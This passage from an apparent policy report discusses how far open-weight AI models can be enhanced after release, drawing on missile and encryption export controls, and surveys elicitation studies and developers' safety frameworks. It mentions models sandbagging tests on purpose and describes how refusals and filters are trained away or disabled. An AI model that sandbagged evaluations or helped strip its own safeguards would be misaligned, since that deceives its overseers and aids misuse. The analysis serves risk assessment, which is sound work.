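Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing scaffolds with each other instead, and by 2026 researchers had done this many times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on software repair. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested models in four scaffolds on long work tasks involving several languages. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop.

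| Test | Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 |
| PolyWorkBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 92.3% | 22.5 |
| PolyWorkBench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 79.3% | 12.7 |
| PolyWorkBench | GLM-5.1 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | 26.7 |

Chance accounts for some of the spread. Claude Sonnet completed between 8 and 11 of the 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold. When the researchers repeated the run in which it completed 11, with nothing changed, it completed 13. On such a small test, a difference of two or three tasks is therefore weak evidence that one scaffold is better than another.

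A poor connection between the scaffold and the test can affect a model's score more than the scaffold's design does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of five scaffolds on one model, in which scores differed by up to 27.4 points. One of the scaffolds scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the test and 73.4 percent with a full one. A tester who stopped at the minimal adapter would have seriously underestimated the model, and a recipient could have closed the gap by writing ordinary software.

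More elaborate use of a model does not always improve its results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found the same model listed at 52.1 percent with one scaffold and 57.8 percent with another on a public test of command-line work. The lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

### Simpler scaffolds for newer models

Other comparisons from 2026 found much smaller differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while two others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold mainly affected the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the command-line scaffold and 1.3 million with one of the others, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with all three.

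*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffold settings for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks. Each model's best score from three runs changed by at most 0.035, and the models ranked in the same order every time. Average scores varied a little more, mostly because some scaffolds made the models less consistent.

A likely explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolding once had to prompt them to do. The agents of 2023 relied on software that prompted the model to divide a task, store its results and reflect on its mistakes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, how the models spent their time depended more on the model than on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30 percent of their time testing, building and checking code in every scaffold. Testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, and a model that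 routinely does this doesn't need software to prompt it.

These results suggest that a refined scaffold adds little to a plain one that works. They do not show that tools have become unimportant, because neither comparison included a model without a working computer, which even the simplest scaffold provided.

The pattern does not hold for every recent model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on PolyWorkBench in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models, and worst in OpenAI's Codex. Training with one scaffold may have left it less able to use another, although the quality of the two scaffolds could also explain the difference. The kind of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, and found a consistency of 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on one of using websites, with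 a wide margin of error.

Where a simple scaffold is enough, testers don't have to build dozens of elaborate ones to get close to what recipients will achieve. But recipients don't need elaborate scaffolds either, so a person with little programming skill can download a free, simple one and get results that would have required a specialist team in 2023.

### Could a regulator test for tool readiness?

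Officials could check whether a word processor had a socket for a module before anyone had made the module. A regulator might hope to check AI models in the same way and place extra duties on those that are ready for tools.

The encryption definition would not help much in deciding which models count as open. A language model needs no special interface for connecting tools, because any program can read its text and send text back. Its input and output therefore resemble the general programming interfaces that the encryption rule excludes. The definition would cover hardly any models if it kept that exclusion and every model if it dropped it.

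A regulator could instead measure how well a model uses tools. Testers would give it unfamiliar tools and count the faulty calls, the error messages it ignored and the tasks it abandoned. Small differences would matter in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish the task about 37 percent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 percent right will finish it about 90 percent of the time.

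The limit would be hard to set, though. Customers want this reliability when they use a model to book travel, repair software or keep accounts, so nearly every useful model would be above any meaningful limit. A model below the limit might not stay there, since Toolformer taught a model to use five tools for about 0.1 percent of its training cost. The reliability results would be more useful to the testers themselves. If a model handles tools badly, they should try another scaffold or some fine-tuning before trusting a low score.

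A lock like Microsoft's would be of limited use on AI models. The provider of a hosted chatbot can restrict it to approved tools, but a customer whose own software calls the model can pass the model's text to any program. Someone who has the weights can run the model in software without a lock, much as Java users could choose the edition that accepted unsigned modules.

Controlling the tools themselves is more promising in some fields. Microsoft's arrangement put the burden on the companies that made encryption modules, and a government could similarly put duties on suppliers of laboratory robots or dangerous chemicals. Even if a model can plan a synthesis, somebody still has to provide the equipment and materials. This approach wouldn't work for hacking, because almost every computer comes with a command line, a programming language and a web browser.

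## Removing limits and giving up one ability for another

A recipient can sometimes make a product more dangerous without adding anything to it. The recipient may be able to remove a restriction set by the maker, or can give up some of one ability to get more of another if the two compete for the same resources. Missile officials have dealt with both problems, because a rocket's maker can program it to fly less far than it could, and a rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead.

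The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement in which governments restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and six allies announced it on April 16, 1987, according to the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Missile Technology Control Regime*. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. A handbook published by FAS describes a "strong presumption" that members will deny these exports. Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* reports that in January 2025 President Biden told US agencies to be more flexible and review some of these exports case by case. Missiles that can reach 300 kilometers only with a payload under 500 kilograms fall into a second, less strict category.

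### How the regime measures a missile

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) bases a missile's range on its "maximum capability based on the design characteristics of the system", assuming full tanks. Officials must determine the range "independently of any external factors such as operational restrictions". Suppose a drone carries fuel for 900 kilometers, but its radio link works only up to 200, and the buyer has promised to stay within 100 kilometers of an airfield. Its range under the annex is 900 kilometers. The annex also assumes a one-way flight, so the seller cannot halve the figure to allow for a return trip.

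Payload is the "total mass that can be carried or delivered", excluding anything the missile needs to stay in flight. For a ballistic missile, it includes fuzes, decoys and removable supports, so a manufacturer cannot lower the figure by counting only the explosive.

The two numbers depend on each other. Suppose a rocket loses 30 kilometers of range for every 100 kilograms added to its payload. (For a real rocket the relationship is not a straight line.)

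| Payload | Range |
|---|---|
| 700 kg | 250 km |
| 600 kg | 280 km |
| 500 kg | 310 km |
| 400 kg | 340 km |

A manufacturer could advertise a rocket as having a range of 250 kilometers, which is below the range limit, or as carrying 400 kilograms, which is below the payload limit. But if the same rocket can carry 500 kilograms for 310 kilometers, it belongs in the strict category however the manufacturer describes it. The annex tells governments to account for this trade-off but gives no formula. In a simple case like this one, an official only has to work out the range with a 500-kilogram payload.

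Real missiles can trade a lot of payload for range. According to a 1999 estimate cited by the Washington Institute, an improved version of Iraq's al-Samoud missile could carry 300 kilograms for 230 kilometers, or 200 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

Under the annex, once a government has approved an export, the supplier can also send software updates to the same buyer, but only if the updates correct defects and do not otherwise improve the product's capability or performance.

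### Iraq's converted Scuds

Iraq bought 819 Scud B missiles from the Soviet Union, starting in 1974, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*. They could fly about 300 kilometers. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, Iran's Scuds could hit Baghdad, but Iraq's could not reach Tehran, which is much farther from the border. Iraqi engineers began work on a longer-range version, called Al Hussein, in 1987, and Iraq reportedly fired the first one at Tehran on February 29, 1988.

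The engineers fitted a lighter warhead and made room for more fuel by adding sections cut from other Scuds, so they used three imported missiles to make two new ones. The table combines figures from the Wisconsin Project and the US Department of Defense, converted to metric units.

| | Scud B | Al Hussein |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | About 1,000 kg | Under 500 kg |
| Propellant | About 3,900 kg | About 5,000 kg |
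| Maximum range | 300 km | 600 to 650 km |
| Radius within which half the missiles land | 1 km | 1.6 to 3.2 km |

Iraq gave up half the warhead and much of the accuracy to get the extra range. The missile also became unstable on its way down and often broke up before impact. These losses mattered little when the target was a city. Iraq's missiles killed about 2,000 Iranians during seven weeks of attacks in early 1988, and more than a quarter of Tehran's ten million people fled.

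The conversion did not breach the missile regime. Neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was a founding member, and the regime restricts what governments export, not what an owner does with a missile afterward. It became illegal for Iraq to keep Al Husseins only on April 3, 1991, after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council banned the country from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

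Iraq clearly breached that limit with a later missile, the Al Samoud 2. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reported that a group of experts had unanimously concluded that both versions of the missile could fly farther than 150 kilometers. According to UN News (2003), the experts relied on data that Iraq had provided, and the UN then required Iraq to destroy the missiles.

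Export controls could still slow Iraq down when it tried to build complete Al Husseins itself. Its factories could not make the guidance gyroscopes or the pumps that feed the engine. One German company contracted to supply 305 pumps and shipped at least 35 before customs officials intervened.

### BrahMos before and after 2016

BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together. It first flew in June 2001, carries a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms and originally had a stated range of 290 kilometers. Its makers chose that figure deliberately, according to IDSA's *BrahMos*, a study from an Indian defense institute. Russia belonged to the missile regime and India did not, so Russia would have violated the regime by helping India build a cruise missile that could fly more than 300 kilometers. Russia's own Oniks, a similar missile, could fly 600 kilometers.

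India joined the regime in 2016. On March 11, 2017, it tested a BrahMos that flew well beyond the old range. Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon* put the distance at 450 kilometers. BrahMos Aerospace's *BRAHMOS Extended Range (ER) missile successfully test-fired* (2017) credited India's membership with removing the cap. The engineers took less than a year to change the software of the fire-control system and the mission computer and make some parts of the propulsion system smaller. The company planned to convert India's existing missiles.

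The extension was lawful because the reason for the cap no longer applied. The missile's current range is less certain. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* inferred a range of about 900 kilometers from the size of the area India closed to aircraft for a January 2024 test. But a closed area does not have to match a missile's range, and IANS's *India sees new enquiries for BrahMos from Gulf, Latin America and Asia* (2026) still gave roughly 450 kilometers for the most advanced versions.

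The old figure of 290 kilometers is also open to question. Gulf Times' *India test fires cruise missile with 450km range* reported that the missile had been able to fly farther all along. If only software limited it, its range was never 290 kilometers under the definition in the 2024 annex. If it needed the smaller parts to fly farther, perhaps because they left more room for fuel, the original figure was at least partly accurate. The published accounts do not establish how much each change contributed. To find out, a government would have had to inspect the missile, because test flights kept within the cap would not show how much farther it could fly.

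### Absent, or present but switched off

In the 1990s, Netscape sold an American version of its browser that used 128-bit encryption keys and an export version that normally used 40-bit keys. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. The export version still contained the code for 128-bit keys, and later releases could use it with the websites of approved banks. Farrell McKay, an Australian programmer, published a free program called Fortify for Netscape that changed the browser's settings so that it could use the longer keys with other sites too. Fortify was a small download, and users did not have to understand encryption to use it.

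The export rules were meant to prevent such changes, but Netscape's restriction worked only until someone outside the United States figured out how to remove it and shared the result.

The exported browser contained strong encryption that was switched off. To restore an ability like this, a recipient only needs to find the switch, and once one person has published it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The Scud, by contrast, could not fly 600 kilometers until Iraq supplied more propellant and larger tanks. When a physical product lacks an ability, each recipient who wants to add it has to provide the missing material again. Iraq used up another Scud for every two missiles it converted.

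An ability that is missing from an AI model is better protected than one that is switched off, but only until someone with enough data and skill adds it and publishes the new weights. Others can then use those weights without repeating the work.

### Refusals, filters and missing knowledge

Developers limit what a model does mostly by training it to refuse certain requests and by running *filters*, separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. On a hosted model, the provider controls both, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the filters as trivial to disable and report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards.

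Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. In 2023 Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, which makes them look altered. Some developers have therefore tried to disrupt how a finished model internally processes dangerous subjects. These methods have worked better than refusal training, but other researchers have consistently undone them with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

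Testing an open-weight model with its refusals on is like measuring the drone's range only as far as its radio link reaches. The score is accurate for a user who changes nothing, but a range measured that way would not count under the missile regime's definition.

Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by removing texts on the subject from the *pretraining data*, the huge collection of text from which the model first learns. A recipient who wants the ability then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

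### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gaps last. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full collection, and for others they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. This removed more than 8 percent of the documents, many of them harmless. In a more careful version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

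The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after pretraining.

That is the best evidence so far that a built-in limit can outlast a removable one, but the attack was small. Its 300 million tokens were about 0.05 percent of the original training text. The attack would take roughly nine hours on one H100 chip, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and would cost under $20 at $2 an hour. The experiment does not show how long a filtered model's limits would last against a recipient with a budget like Cursor's.

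The study also used small models that the researchers had not tried to make competitive. They stopped training the unfiltered model when it could answer about half of the test questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A larger model might learn the missing subject from fewer examples, or piece it together from harmless texts that the filter let through.

The filtered models could still use information about the removed subject when the researchers put it into their input, as a search tool might. A developer who removes a subject from the training data and then connects the model to a search engine may therefore undo much of the filtering. A safeguard that disrupted the model's processing of the subject helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

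### A biological model without certain viruses

In 2025 the Arc Institute released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. It predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model predicted such sequences poorly.

James Black and colleagues tested this safeguard later that year in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model could also pick out mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade immunity, although that virus was not in the new training data. It did this only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result is 1.

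The fine-tuning therefore restored only part of the ability, and only weakly. Better prediction is also far from designing a working virus. Still, Black and colleagues measured a gain where O'Brien and colleagues had found strong resistance. The two experiments used different kinds of model and different tests, so they don't show which filter was stronger. In both cases, the protection depends on how hard the missing data is to get.

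### Tamper resistance in 2026

A *tamper-resistant* model keeps its safeguards when a recipient tries to change it. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make removing them so laborious that fewer people manage it.

By their account, filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective, possibly because of how the company carried it out. Outsiders can't compare the attempts because developers publish too little about how much data they removed.

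Hacking is an especially hard case for filtering, because removing the subject would also make the model worse at defense. Programmers who defend a network need to know how attackers break in. A developer could leave out a whole branch of virology and disappoint few customers, but hardly anyone would want a programming model that knew nothing about security flaws.

Developers should report tamper resistance together with the attack the model withstood. A reader can compare "resisted 300 million tokens of training" with the budget of a likely recipient. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" without describing the attack suggests that its resistance is a fixed property, like the number of slots in a computer, and no current method makes it fixed.

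### What a specialized model gives up

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so a gain in one field can cause losses elsewhere. Researchers call severe losses of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on programming and mathematics. Training all the weights generally produced larger gains in those subjects than training a small LoRA addition, but also larger losses on other tasks.

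A model can also get worse at something that its new test does not measure. When DeepSeek trained its V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, the model improved greatly at mathematics, but its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. These problems did not lower its score on a test that checked only the final answer.

An average score can hide such a trade. Suppose a model scores 50 percent in each of ten subjects, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the average reaches 60. A recipient fine-tunes it on chemistry. Its chemistry score rises to 85, and its score in each of the other nine subjects falls to 45. The new average is

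(85 + 9 × 45) ÷ 10 = 49

The average has fallen by a point, while the chemistry score has risen by 35. Evo 2 is a more extreme case. It would fail any general knowledge test because it does not process ordinary language, but such a test would not measure what it can do with a genome.

The missile regime handled this problem by fixing one quantity and considering how large the other could get. A tester of models could similarly take one dangerous field at a time and fine-tune the model for it, regardless of the effect on its other abilities. The limit would then apply to the score in that field. Other scores would matter only if the dangerous task required those abilities, as a weapon needs some minimum payload to be worth launching.

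General ability matters for many tasks, but a recipient can make up for its loss by pairing a specialized model with an unmodified one. For example, a model that knows a lot of chemistry but can no longer follow a long plan would be of limited use to someone without training, unless an unmodified model did the planning and the specialized one answered technical questions. A missile, by contrast, has to carry its own warhead. Specializing a model also does not always weaken its other abilities, since the *s1* model got better at science questions as well as mathematics. Testers therefore cannot assume that a specialized model will be weak at other tasks, and they would underestimate the danger if they tested it only on its own.

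## Estimating before release what a model could become

To estimate a model's reachable capability before release, a developer can improve the model with the means a recipient would have and then test the improved version. This requires an experiment, whereas officials could look up a computer's maximum configuration in a catalog.

### The assessment step by step

The testers first list the recipients who worry them and the harm each might attempt. They base the list on reports of past attacks and on how the model will be released, since open weights reach people whom a hosted service could turn away. The list can mislead if it treats recipients as separate, so the testers also have to consider what the stronger teams are likely to share with the weaker ones.

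Testers then assign each recipient a budget of money, skill and time. A small criminal group might get $50,000, two programmers and six months. To set these figures, testers need to know chip prices, programmers' wages and roughly what data the group could collect. Data is easy to overlook, and for the psychology model it was far harder to get than the computation. Budgets go out of date as computation gets cheaper.

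Next, the testers use the budget to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it, connect tools, write scaffolding and give it long or repeated runs. This produces an enhanced model and a record of the resources used to make it. The testers may pick a poor method or stop too early. The model may also *sandbag*, meaning that it does badly on purpose because it has recognized a test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff respond by finding a method that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a cautiously high score.

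Testers then give the enhanced model tests that resemble the harmful task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, because they cannot ask it to help build a real weapon. They compare its scores with the threshold and with the scores of human experts and of models that recipients already have. The tests may leave out the hardest part of the real task, and scores on small tests are noisy.

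Finally, the testers add a safety margin for techniques that nobody has developed yet. To set it, they have to guess how fast such techniques will improve the model and how long the estimate has to hold. A bad guess can make the estimate badly wrong, even if the earlier measurements were careful.

Without the margin, the result is only a lower bound. If the testers got the model to complete 40 percent of the tasks, a recipient with the same means could also reach 40 percent, and a more inventive one could do better. Tse and colleagues say such experiments give a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights, but this is true only if no recipient is better at extracting capabilities than the testers.

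### What $36 buys

Hacking suits this kind of assessment because success is easy to check. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led team (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it could improve a hacking agent with eight hours of computation on an H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and was tested on 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. At first it solved 58 percent of them in a single attempt. The best use of the eight hours raised that score to over 81 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent.

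The team did not use a stronger model or expert advice, because outside help would have made it unclear how much the original model had contributed. Of the five methods they tried, the best was to have the model study its last failure and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. More attempts and longer attempts also helped, though each addition helped less than the one before.

The other methods changed the agent before the test. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts improved its score on new puzzles. Training it on them for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. The model also found a better version of its own scaffolding, although scores varied a lot between versions.

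The headline gain is the difference between one attempt before the enhancement and repeated attempts after it. A tester who had allowed ten attempts from the start would have found a smaller difference. An attacker facing a live system that locks an account after several failures would have to rely on preparation, which improved results less on such a small budget.

Even so, company and government tests at the time left out most of these methods. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations. Anthropic's allowed 30 attempts and OpenAI's allowed 12, but none of the seven had the model rewrite its instructions, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffolding.

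Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has stopped. This advice is sound, but following it can be expensive, as AISI's hacking tests showed. A tester who runs out of money before the score levels off needs a larger margin.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI gave a team of its researchers a much larger budget to try to make the bigger of the model's two versions as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and millions of dollars for computation, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

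Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it answered questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they created more training examples for that task. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles in a command-line environment. It could search the web there too, but they blocked sites that contained the solutions.

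They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might already get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, which a model reaches in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

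| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
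| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

The released version scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent on those questions, but it still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols.

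Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking, and the gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The model found useful information with the browser in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them.

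OpenAI concluded that even a determined attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to the general level of o3, which was below High. It also concluded that the model would add at most a little to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The fine-tuned model was closer to the High threshold than this suggests. It roughly matched o3 on the SecureBio tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how far o3 was from High, and they added no numerical margin for later techniques.

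### Could another team have gone further?

An obvious objection is that only one team tried, and its effort was limited. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their training data was small, their scaffolding was simple and they had not tried further general training on the biology texts left out of the original data. Results with other developers' models give reason to take the objection seriously. Two later teams raised the score of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model well above its level at release, and Cursor used more computation on Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot had, far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could use.

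In the study's defense, few attackers have training software as good as OpenAI's. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which many recipients could do themselves. The more sophisticated methods apparently added little, so another strong team using 2025 techniques would probably have reached a similar level.

The hacking result is less reassuring because a better scaffold or a later training method could fix a model's tendency to abandon tasks too soon, and the people who developed that fix would not need to know anything about hacking.

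OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model. Involving SecureBio reduced the risk of bias, but only in biology. An independent team could repeat the whole experiment on the published weights, but its findings would come too late to affect the release. Tse and colleagues note that outside auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings to do this kind of work before release.

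Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, and those models may have had similar hidden potential. The omission probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it does not undermine the decision to release gpt-oss.

But small increases compound. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more capable than the best model before it, the tenth is 63 percent more capable than the model the first was compared with. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and recommended also considering the absolute level of danger.

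Such a comparison also goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated every model they tested well below High in hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the hosted model Astra had reached Critical, the next level above High. A developer who compared a new open-weight model with Astra would therefore be using a baseline that OpenAI considers dangerous without strong safeguards.

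### How large should the margin be?

For a measure that can grow by multiplication, testers can calculate a margin as follows:

estimated level = measured level × (yearly factor)^(years until reassessment)

The yearly factor is how much new techniques would improve the same model in a year. In this example, which uses invented numbers, testers enhance a model within the recipient's budget and find that its time horizon, the measure AISI uses for hacking, is 4 hours. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the time horizon reaches 10 hours.

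| Yearly factor | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the model reaches 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours | 2 years 3 months |
| 2 | 5.7 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 1 year 4 months |
| 3 | 6.9 hours | 12 hours | 36 hours | 10 months |
| 5 | 8.9 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 7 months |

If the developer reassesses the model after six months, the model stays below the threshold with every factor in the table. If the next assessment is a year away, the model stays below the threshold with a factor of 2 but passes it with a factor of 3. The testers can also divide the 10-hour threshold by the factor to find which models need safeguards now. With a factor of 3 and a year until the next assessment, they should apply the safeguards to any model that measures more than 10 ÷ 3 hours, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

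So the answer depends on the factor, and nobody has a reliable value for it. Published results have yielded only rough guesses, partly because researchers have seldom measured how well enhancements combine. Compute-equivalent gains do not solve this, because five times as much training compute may not make a model's time horizon five times as long.

The factor in the formula should cover only techniques that appear after the test, since the measurement already includes the known ones. A steady factor is accurate only if improvements keep multiplying, and they may slow down as a small model approaches its limits. The formula also fails for percentages, because a model that completes 60 percent of its tasks cannot double its score.

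The developer of a hosted model can choose how far ahead to estimate, then reassess the model and add safeguards when that period ends. Reassessing an open-weight model may inform the next release, but it does not change the copies people already have. The estimate for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the time until attackers have something better to use. If a stronger open-weight model is likely to appear within a year, gains in the first model's capabilities during its second year matter much less.

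### What company policies say about later enhancement

The large developers' safety policies used to contain fixed rules on when to test again. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a new assessment after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the amount of training with improvements in training methods. A 2024 version also called for a new assessment after six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

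In May 2025 Anthropic was asking whether a model would stay below its thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That question covered only the advances its staff expected.

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The schedule gives its staff a regular opportunity to consider new enhancements, but an outsider cannot predict how much allowance the staff will make for those enhancements.

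OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses later enhancement more directly. Staff treat a one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolding and elicitation methods keep improving. They apply "appropriate safety margins", which the framework does not quantify. They have sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because they could not rule out that it was. They also record foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and a new technique could be one such condition.

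OpenAI's Critical level for hacking explicitly includes tools, so testers must supply them. Astra reached that level because OpenAI believes the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

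Google DeepMind says it runs early-warning tests and applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which gives it a margin (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second kind of threshold, the *tracked capability level*, in some fields. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

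Meta's 2025 framework came closest to naming recipients. It had testers prepare the model with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker could find at the time, which covers known techniques but not later ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists Meta among the seven companies that addressed elicitation.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They also want companies to update their safeguards when scaffolding improves, even if the model stays the same.

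The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, the median was 17 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent there, compared with 75 percent in risk governance. A company looking for a better way to set thresholds therefore could copy little from its competitors.

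These grades measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised. They also predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those versions still leave the size of the margin to the judgment of each company's staff.

Comparison with competitors has meanwhile become more important. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one company could let developers with weaker protections set the pace. Its board and an independent trust must approve any report in which its staff rely heavily on the argument that other models already pose similar dangers. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

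### Speculation and irreversible release

A worst-case assessment can block almost any release if the assessor chooses a large enough factor. With a factor of 5, the model in the example goes from 4 hours to 100 in two years. A developer who withholds the model on that basis may never learn whether the estimate was right, because hardly anyone outside the company will be able to try enhancing it.

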